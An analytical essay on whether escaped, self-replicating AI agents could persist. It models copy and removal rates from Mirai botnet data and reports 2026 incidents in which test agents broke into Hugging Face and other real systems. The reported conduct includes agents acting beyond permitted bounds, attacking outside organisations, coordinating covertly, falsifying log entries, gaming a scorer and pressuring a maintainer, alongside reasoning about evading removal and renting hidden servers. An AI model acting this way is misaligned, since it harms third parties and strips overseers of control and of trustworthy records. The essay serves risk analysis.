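If each copy of an agent makes new copies at a daily rate a and is removed at a daily rate b, it lasts 1/b days on average and makes a/b new copies in that time. The number of copies grows only if a is greater than b, which means each copy more than replaces itself before it is removed. The number then doubles every ln 2 / (a − b) days.

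A small population can also die out by bad luck. If the rates are constant and a is above b, a single copy's line eventually dies out with probability b/a. If a is twice b, half of escapes by a single copy would fail, compared with about one in a thousand escapes by ten copies together.

Some of the best evidence on the removal rate, b, comes from Mirai, the 2016 worm that took over household devices. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied 40 customers with infected devices at a medium-sized European internet provider. The provider quarantined these customers, blocking their access to nearly all websites and showing them instructions for removing the infection. Within 14 days, 92% were free of it. If the removal rate was constant, then e^(−14b) = 0.08, so b is about 0.18 per day. Each copy would have to make another roughly every five and a half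 days to keep the number of copies constant.

The 92% applies only to these 40 customers between November 2017 and April 2018. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 80% to 97%, which corresponds to one new copy every four to nine days. The table shows the same calculation for the other groups in the study.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time | Implied b per day | Each copy must make another every |
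|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 0.18 | 5.5 days |
| Notified by email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 0.10 | 9.5 days |
| Not notified | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 0.10 | 10.4 days |
| Business customers, not notified | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 0.06 | 16 days |

Most customers got rid of Mirai without being notified, probably because the worm doesn't survive a restart. An agent that could make its program run again after a restart would avoid much of this natural removal. If the rates of natural removal and quarantine add up, quarantine accounts for only about 0.08 of the daily removal rate of 0.18, and the agent could offset that by having each copy make one new copy every 12 days.

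The provider's daily reports also included only about a tenth of the infected devices that the researchers could detect. If quarantine reached one infected device in ten and the rest recovered at the same rate as those of customers who received no notice, about 76% would be clean after 14 days. Each copy would then need to make another only about every ten days to keep the number of copies steady.

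Other details favour the defenders. Quarantine stops a copy from reaching most of the internet, so it can't spread even while running. Half of the quarantined customers were also clean within 26 hours, much sooner than the 14-day average suggests. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic's smaller model needed 28 to 51 hours to prepare a household device. On those figures, customers would have cleaned more than half of the devices before the agent was ready to copy itself again. But the 26 hours began only when the provider acted on a report, and the reports relied partly on Mirai's constant scanning for new targets. An agent that scanned less might go unnoticed for longer.

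A copy that runs across several devices, as Anthropic's larger model did across 15 television boxes, would be more fragile. If losing any one box stops the model, and owners remove each infection independently at the natural rate of 0.10 per day, a copy lasts about 17 hours on average, but preparing one takes 71 to 150 hours. An agent would therefore need spare devices and a way to replace lost ones while the model kept running.

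### Palisade's simulator and the supply of targets

Palisade's public simulator suggests a very different speed. It uses the copying times and success rates from Palisade's tests and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus made 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulation, which is one doubling about every 53 minutes, or an a of about 19 per day.

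Removing copies as fast as the quarantined customers did would barely matter at that speed. With a b of 0.18, the population would still reach nearly 12,000. The supply of targets matters far more. If there are only K suitable machines, and copying slows in proportion to the share already taken, the population levels off at

N = K(1 − b/a)

With the simulator's a and a b of 0.18, the copies would fill 99% of the suitable machines, but there might not be many suitable machines. If K is 1,000, the population would nearly reach its limit in less than a day. A slow household worm with an a of 0.25 would fill only 28% of the available devices.

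The formula assumes that an agent can take over a cleaned machine again. If owners also repair the flaw that let the agent in, K shrinks, and the population can die out without anyone finding every copy. Çetin and colleagues saw only 5% of 97 customers infected again over five months. In their laboratory, Mirai reinfected vulnerable devices within minutes, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

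Palisade's researchers call the simulator's result an upper limit. The Mirai botnet's early growth shows how spread can slow when targets run short. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that it began on 1 August 2016 from a single machine and doubled every 76 minutes. By the end of the first day it had infected more than 65,000 devices. Its peak of over 600,000 was only about three doublings higher, which would have taken another four hours at the original rate, but Bursztein dates the peak to September.

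### What kept ordinary botnets going?

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that someone controls remotely. Botnets are a useful test of whether persistence needs judgement, because the software on the devices follows fixed rules and any judgement has to come from the people who run the botnet.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, spread to millions of Windows computers. Its creators released several new versions over the next five months, while a coalition of companies blocked the web addresses that the creators could use to send it instructions. The creators then seem to have abandoned it, but it remained on large numbers of unrepaired computers for years.

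Mirai lasted because new people kept taking it up. After its code became public, other groups made their own versions, and one group added a way to infect a new kind of router. Authorities arrested the person behind an attack on Deutsche Telekom, but that didn't stop the other groups. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, which tracks Mirai-like infections over more than four years, describes Mirai variants as still among the dominant malware families for household devices.

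Kimwolf was a working botnet for a much shorter time. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026), its operators started it in October 2025 using an older botnet, Aisuru. On 2 January 2026, the security company Synthient published the flaw that had let Kimwolf spread quickly, and its growth slowed. In March, about five months after Kimwolf began, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany took down the servers and web addresses behind it and three other botnets.

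Running Kimwolf took continuous work. Its operators rented it to other criminals and used it to flood websites with junk traffic. Canadian police arrested the alleged main operator in May. KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reports that he had done little to keep his criminal identity separate from his real one. Kimwolf had also been used to attack US Department of Defense addresses, which led the department's investigators to pursue the case. These were failures of judgement rather than technical skill, since Kimwolf's software was good enough to take over more than a million devices.

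Quieter botnets can do better. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) describes one that grew from 74,000 Android television devices in 2023 to more than ten million by 2025. Its operators used it for advertising fraud, which attracts less attention than knocking websites offline. The two cases suggest that what a botnet does with its devices may affect its survival as much as how it spreads, though two cases can't prove that restraint made the difference.

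Botnet operators also compete with each other for devices. After US authorities charged the alleged operator of another botnet in August 2025, rivals quickly took over up to 95,000 of its devices, according to Jacobs, and Aisuru captured more than a quarter of them. An escaped agent would compete for the same insecure machines. Rivals could raise b by removing its copies and lower a by reaching machines first.

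Software without judgement can spread quickly and remain on neglected machines for years, but keeping a botnet useful while people fight it has required human decisions about new targets, customers and risk. Some of the work is technical. Michael Bailey, who co-wrote the main study of the Mirai worm, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that people had to adapt it to each new type of processor. He thinks AI could automate this, although he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it convincingly. It is easy to check whether adapted software works, but hard to check whether an attack is worth the attention it will attract.

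A large population of agents might sometimes keep running even if not every copy had good judgement. If copies behaved differently, defenders would remove the reckless ones first and leave the cautious ones to spread. Mirai had some of this variety because it had many operators. But copies of one model with the same prompt are likely to make similar mistakes, so defenders who learned to recognise one copy might quickly find many others.

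### Are large models too conspicuous to move?

Mirai was small enough to run on a camera, but an agent has to bring a large model with it or use one running elsewhere. *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, from Global News, reports that some security experts doubt agents could spread like botnets, because the models would be too big to move efficiently and would lack computing power. Moving Palisade's larger Qwen model, which is 119 gigabytes, in an hour would require an upload speed of about 260 megabits per second, which is faster than many home connections.

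Companies take a median of ten days to notice intruders, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. If half of all copies lasted that long, b would be about 0.07, and each copy would need to make another only every two weeks. But this median covers intrusions in general, and few intruders move files this large or take over expensive processors. Automatic monitoring can also be faster, as when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged ROME's traffic.

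People usually reply that capable models are getting smaller. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits, a ninth the size of Palisade's larger model. This compression can make a model less accurate, and smaller models still struggle with the full task. But if small models become capable enough, defenders will get much less warning from the size of the transfer.

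Computing power is a harder problem. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of a model, but that their combined output would match at most about 40 H100 processors. Renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Palisade gives. So a population of copies could be very large and hard to remove, yet unable to do very much.

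Bailey expects a real AI botnet to put only a small coordinating program on each device and take instructions from a model running elsewhere. This would avoid the conspicuous transfer of model weights and the problem of devices lacking the computing power to run the model. But unlike copies that carry their own weights, these devices would depend on the machine running the model. Defenders could disable the botnet by finding that machine, much as they disabled Kimwolf through its servers. An agent can use several such machines, but then it has to protect all of them.

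### Would hidden copies be impossible to shut down?

METR argued in 2024 that shutting down a large population of scattered, well-hidden copies would be impractical. Others have since made similar claims. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is close to the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. CBS News reports in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* that researchers at Anthropic recommend preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay".

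The history of botnets supports part of this view. Conficker outlived the effort to control it, and new versions of Mirai survived individual arrests. Defenders may also not try very hard. Çetin and colleagues warn that quarantine will be hard to extend to more customers because internet providers have little incentive to pay for it.

But defenders can succeed without finding every copy, as long as they keep b above a. Internet providers, manufacturers and cloud companies can each help. National borders slow this work, but the operation against Kimwolf involved three countries.

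Hiding also limits what the agent can do. A copy that searches for targets, earns money or communicates with other copies produces traffic that somebody may notice. Doing less lowers b, but it also lowers a. A completely inactive copy might stay on a forgotten server for years without adding to the population. According to Futurism, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, told the Guardian that Palisade's results might look much less frightening on a network with even a medium level of monitoring.

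These arguments work best for stolen machines, whose owners want them back, and less well for computing power that an agent pays for. If an agent rents a server under a plausible name and pays on time, the cloud company has no infection to clean up, so the removal rates from Mirai don't apply. To shut the agent down, the company would first have to recognise that its customer was an agent outside human control, so b could be very low. The main limit on growth would then be how quickly the agent could earn the rent for another copy.

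## What happened when agents reached real systems in 2026?

Botnets and laboratory tests give only indirect evidence of how agents would cope with real networks and their defenders. More direct evidence came in 2026, when agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. The agents were working on security exercises with clear success conditions, and nobody had asked them to escape. Their attempts to finish the exercises took them into environments that nobody had prepared for them.

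### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. The success condition seems clear, since the agent either has the right string or doesn't, but some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining its records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in software they all used. Over about five days, roughly 1,200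 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The choice of model probably mattered too. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

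On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them on the board. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They ran their own commands in 41 parts of the company's data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calculates that they gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first getting in.

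OpenAI's agents had to improvise far more than the agent in Palisade's replication tests, which was given a named target with a planted flaw. They had to discover that other agents existed, guess that Hugging Face might hold something useful, and find their own way from one system to the next. They also found flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about. No person picked the target for them, unlike in an AI-assisted espionage campaign in 2025.

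### A scorer that didn't exist

The agents did not need to attack anyone. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. They held back from submitting it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI used no such scorer, so, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the string.

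They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this imaginary obstacle. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These counts are approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol did the classification and the investigators did not have time to check it in detail. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting.

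The task had two of METR's messiness factors. The agents didn't know exactly how OpenAI would score their work, and they couldn't easily check, because each could submit only once and stopped running afterwards. So the task was messy for the agents but not for OpenAI. An agent hiding from a security team would have the same problem, though one copying itself would not. The hiding agent might put a lot of effort into avoiding a check that nobody was making.

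The agents also struggled to explain events they had not caused. Their test environments sometimes reset, and their early explanations for this were wrong. One agent told others to prepare for a reset that did not come when it predicted. Another eventually built an automatic log to tell the competing explanations apart, which seems to have settled a minor point. The agents could correct such errors, but only after getting more data from the environment.

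The break-in succeeded, but it probably did not bring the agents closer to a passing score. OpenAI claims that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' interest in Hugging Face fell partly because they weren't learning anything useful about the scorer, and that most of them probably stopped before they could submit an answer.

### Cooperation and conflict between agents

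One agent with an unusually large budget took on organising the others. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest.

This changes how the retry formula applies. For a single agent, an experiment that crashes its machine ends the effort, so d, the chance that a failure prevents further attempts, is 1. In a group, the others can learn from the crash and keep trying. When one agent tried a risky way to force a reset and never came back, others warned everyone not to repeat it. A group can keep d low even if each member gets only one attempt. But OpenAI was paying for all the computing, whereas an escaped population would have to replace every copy it lost.

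The cooperation was also unreliable. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another asked everyone to leave its work alone, then found that somebody had changed it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of their analysis, may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

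In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, agents with conflicting coding tasks on shared machines began locking one another out. The agents on OpenAI's message board had little reason to do this, since they were all trying to beat the same scorer. Copies of an escaped agent might cooperate for the same reason if they shared a goal. If they had different goals and competed for the same machines, they might remove one another, leaving fewer for defenders to remove.

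### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases it found, and a later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth. In each case, a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

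Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. In the Opus 4.7 case, the model attacked the same company in four runs. The other cases involved one run each.

| Model | What it had to work out | Its main mistake | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | What to do after accidentally making its own target unreachable | It took an outsider's machine for part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
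| Claude Opus 4.7 | Where else to look after failing to find the information | It assumed that it was allowed to attack a real company with a similar name | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | How to get an account on a public software repository | It treated the real internet as a simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Where to look after its target had shut down automatically | It concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

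Mythos 5 improvised the most. It decided to publish malicious code on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and spent about 1,300 of its roughly 1,900 actions trying. It needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It looked for money to pay for a number and found none, then eventually found an email provider that didn't require one.

Fifteen outside systems installed the code before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that examine new software. One company's system leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. Mythos 5 was impressively persistent, but the result had nothing to do with the exercise. The failed search for money also gives a little evidence about whether models can support themselves, because one of the most capable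 models of mid-2026 couldn't pay for a phone number.

None of these break-ins required much technical ingenuity. Anthropic found that in the first three cases the models relied on basic techniques and well-known weaknesses. The models also didn't have to break out of their test environment. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to clarify that the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

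### Did the agents believe they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn much of that defence. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing, and that it relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed.

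The change is based mainly on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run by itself, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time. For example, when security companies' scanners installed the model's code, the model mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise.

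The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the code. When they gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only telling it outright that it had reached the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it started looking for a simulated one.

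The other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the organisers had arranged it. When researchers asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it wasn't. It eventually stopped by itself, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

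This habit of explaining away evidence could help an agent trying to escape, because the agent would keep going where a more careful one might give up. But an agent that mistakes a security scanner for part of a game might also misread signs that somebody has discovered it.

### When the goal is clear but out of reach

In most of these cases, agents went out of bounds after the permitted route had failed. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise as soon as it realised it had lost its target. The command failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried to quit seven more times during the run. When researchers offered the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, it did so within four turns in every replay that started from the point where it found its target gone.

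A well-specified goal may therefore encourage an agent to improvise in harmful ways if it can neither reach the goal legitimately nor stop. Training can reinforce this behavior. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results in unintended ways. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Over part of a training run for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often.

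This strengthens the argument that agents improve most at whatever a computer can grade. If a grader checks only the result, breaking out of the test environment can be one way to earn the reward, so agents may get some practice at it even though OpenAI did not set out to train them to do it.

### Agents with deliberate internet access

In another incident, AISI deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for a security test, with the model's usual safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. In one, the agent pressured the maintainer of a real software project, who refused its request.

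AISI's count amounts to about 8% of runs, whereas Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not comparable, because many of the agents in Anthropic's records may never have found the open connection, and AISI's count may include much milder actions than a break-in. Still, AISI's figure is probably the better guide to what this model does when it can reach the internet freely.

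The maintainer's refusal also illustrates an obstacle that most replication tests leave out, which is that people can say no. An agent can break into a computer with a known flaw every time, but when a person refuses, it has to judge whether to persist, try somebody else or drop the plan. Each further message makes it more likely that somebody will raise the alarm.

In a separate case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This is further evidence that agents can reach sensitive systems, but opening files falls far short of keeping access to them.

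### Who noticed the agents, and when?

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after they first broke in. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, knowing that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its network.

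OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a previous message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of a shared service only after their traffic knocked it offline on 4 July. The company replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

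Anthropic took much longer to find its less conspicuous cases. It found the first three on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. It didn't find the fourth, from January, until August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed anything. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious as these four.

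The victim of an attack by hundreds of agents stopped it within two days, while single agents that worked for a day or so went unnoticed for months, even though Anthropic found no attempts by them to conceal evidence. These are only a few cases, but quieter botnets have also sometimes lasted longer.

Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their actions, almost always to fool the imaginary scorer rather than people. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two claims may refer to different logs. The investigators found no extensive falsification, but they acknowledge they might have missed it.

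### Would an escaped agent do as well?

Both companies emphasise that they had switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. In OpenAI's early experiments, agents attacked outside infrastructure over 100 times less often when they had the instructions and harness of its commercial products. Anthropic found that filters it now uses would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These findings are reassuring about ordinary use but less so about escape, because a model running on somebody else's hardware would have only the safeguards that the new operator chose to keep.

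Newer models also seem more restrained. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates measure willingness rather than ability. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the results may not carry over to the real internet.

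Weak targets explain the success of Anthropic's agents better than that of OpenAI's. Anthropic's agents got in through basic security failings and a connection that should have been closed. OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier between their test environment and the internet, then move through a working company's systems. Login details that people had left exposed helped them, but such lapses are common enough that an escaped agent could also expect to find some.

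A more important limitation is that the agents depended on their developers. They ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's computers and never had to pay their own way. Early on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once, including the main coordinators, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. Some of the remaining agents thought the service was overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait for it to recover.

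None of the agents is known to have sustained itself outside its developer's control. This is only weak evidence that they couldn't, since they were trying to pass a test and had no evident reason to keep running afterward. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

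The agents' achievements sometimes outlasted the agents themselves. OpenAI erased their message board on 6 July, and agents in the next round of tests had built another by 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software. Nobody had planned this, and it did not require any single agent to keep running. OpenAI could end it by shutting down the models and rebuilding the affected systems, because it controlled the machines that all the agents ran on.

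## Does serious harm still depend on strategy and improvisation?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were good at getting into systems but poor at judging whether it was worth the effort. They spent days on a break-in that probably didn't help them, and OpenAI paid for the computing. An agent that had to support itself could not afford many decisions like that. This suggests a narrower version of the reassurance, in which agents may be able to carry out most steps of an escape or an attack but would still need strategic judgement to cause serious harm. They would have to choose what to attempt, when, and at what risk, without any check to show whether they had chosen correctly.

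### What METR found in early 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) supports this version. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as finding security flaws and rebuilding existing programs. Agents did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

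In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents do this kind of work well, and can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. An agent can easily check whether the new program behaves like the old one, so it can find and fix its mistakes one at a time. An agent hiding from a security team has no such test, even if it only has to hide for an afternoon.

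METR also concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. However, it concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The attack on Hugging Face about two months later loosely fits this judgement. Agents started it without permission and the company locked them out within two days, but those agents were not trying to survive.

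METR's evidence on judgement is thinner than its evidence on software. It used six benchmarks, but for open-ended work it relied on eight challenge tasks, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also drew on what the companies told it and on what nobody had yet seen agents do. This is enough to show that agents have weak judgement, but not to measure how fast they are improving. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

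### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working from China had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government departments. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operations, and people stepped in only at a few critical stages, according to *"Антропик" сообщила о массовой кибершпионской кампании, где 80-90% действий выполнял ИИ*, an article on the Russian news site АПН.

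That percentage counts operations and doesn't show how much each one mattered. Probing a thousand machines might count as a thousand operations, while deciding which organisation to spy on might count as one. To find out what the people contributed, somebody would have to run a similar campaign without them and compare the results.

Still, if people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations as they could without AI. This assumes that a critical decision takes a person as long as an average operation. If the decisions take longer, the gain is smaller.

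Some people doubt Anthropic's account. Schneier (2025) reproduced part of it on his blog in *AI as Cyberattacker*, and one reader repeated another's verdict that the paper "smells like bullshit", adding that others had dismissed it as marketing hype. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model look capable, but an equally obvious interest in not making it look useful to spies. The exact percentage is best treated as a company estimate. If the sceptics are right, people did more of the work than Anthropic reported, which would strengthen the case that the campaign needed them.

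### The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack

AISI has tested whether agents can carry out a long attack without human help. In its simulation, The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

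| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | not stated |

If every step were equally hard, a completion rate of 3 in 10 would imply a success rate of about 96% per step, and 6 in 10 would imply about 98%, so doubling the completion rate would take only a small improvement per step. With ten attempts per version, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, that no model had completed before.

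These results show that agents can sustain a plan over dozens of steps, but not that they can do so against opposition, because nobody was defending the network and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's designers also made sure a complete route existed. A real network may not have one, so an attacker has to judge when to stop looking.

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. On average it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that it's impossible to tell from such results whether a model stalls because it lacks a technical skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Failing this test therefore doesn't necessarily show poor judgement.

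AISI said in April and May that it planned to add active defences. It announced no results from tests with these defences in the posts listed on its blog up to late October.

### Tests with active defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack simulated networks while other agents defended them. The attacker, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to collect hidden strings that proved it had reached particular machines.

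| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 strings | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 strings | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending the whole network worked every time. A single agent with control of all 30 machines used only one to two dollars' worth of computing. Defending one machine hardly helped, because the attacker could go around it. In the smaller network, the attacker used a second web server with the same flaw.

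The zeros probably overstate what defenders could do in practice. The defending agents had administrator access and full knowledge of the network. On the 30-machine network, they cut off every server before the attacker had established itself. A company could not keep its servers cut off for long without stopping its own work. So the hour-long tests mainly show that an agent can't get in after a defender has cut off access, and they are weaker evidence about whether it could outwit a defender who has to leave some access open.

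Two professional training exercises were more realistic, though the defenders still had a 30-minute head start. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a simulated company, the defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its earlier speed and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%.

When a smaller model defended the simulated company, it noticed the attacker ten times sooner. But it failed to change the necessary passwords and locked itself out of its own systems. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Defence also takes judgement, so an attacker with poor judgement may still win against a defender with worse judgement.

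*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could choose their targets well. It used eight company-like networks with 156 machines, 113 of which were decoys. Some networks had antivirus software, traps, or an AI defender that reacted to suspicious behaviour. Starting from one entry point, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 15.0%.

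The agents coped well with some defences. When antivirus software removed one of their tools, they could alter it and regain access. But they kept setting off traps and leaving warnings for defenders to find. They also wasted much time on machines with no useful weakness, and often failed to search the machines they had taken for information that would have helped them advance. Liu and colleagues say an experienced human tester would have set better priorities. These failures match the weaknesses METR found, although the overall scores don't separate the defended networks from the undefended ones.

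### What could replace good judgement?

Even if all these results are right, agents' poor judgement may not offer much protection. Agents are improving at messy tasks as well as tidy ones, and they may be able to achieve the same outcomes without good judgement.

AI systems have improved on messy tasks, but no test has tracked strategic judgement by itself for long enough to show a trend. METR's 2025 data cover mostly short tasks, few of which had an opponent. The idea that judgement will improve as fast as programming has is therefore conjecture.

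There is better evidence that repeated attempts can partly replace good choices. Liu and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at every task. They also tested agents with a single attempt and detailed hints about where the weaknesses were. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5.

| Type of task | One attempt (average) | At least one success in three attempts | One attempt with detailed hints (average) |
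|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using flaws in web applications | 16.1% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through a company network | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

Two extra attempts helped the agent 72% as much as the hints did on web applications and 84% as much on company networks, so an agent that doesn't know where to look can make up for much of that by trying again.

But repetition has limits. Three attempts raised the success rate on company networks to 43.9%. The rate would have reached 68% if the attempts had been independent and every task equally hard, so the agent must have failed some tasks repeatedly. The researchers also reset each network between attempts, so no defender could learn from a failure. This made d zero in the retry formula, and it would be higher in a real network.

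GPT-5.5 failed more than half of the tasks even with detailed hints. These hints identified specific weaknesses, which is much more guidance than a human strategist could usually give. Better judgement alone would therefore not have made it a reliable attacker.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. A group of agents could similarly build on each other's partial successes, but only where defenders had failed to clean up properly after the earlier attack.

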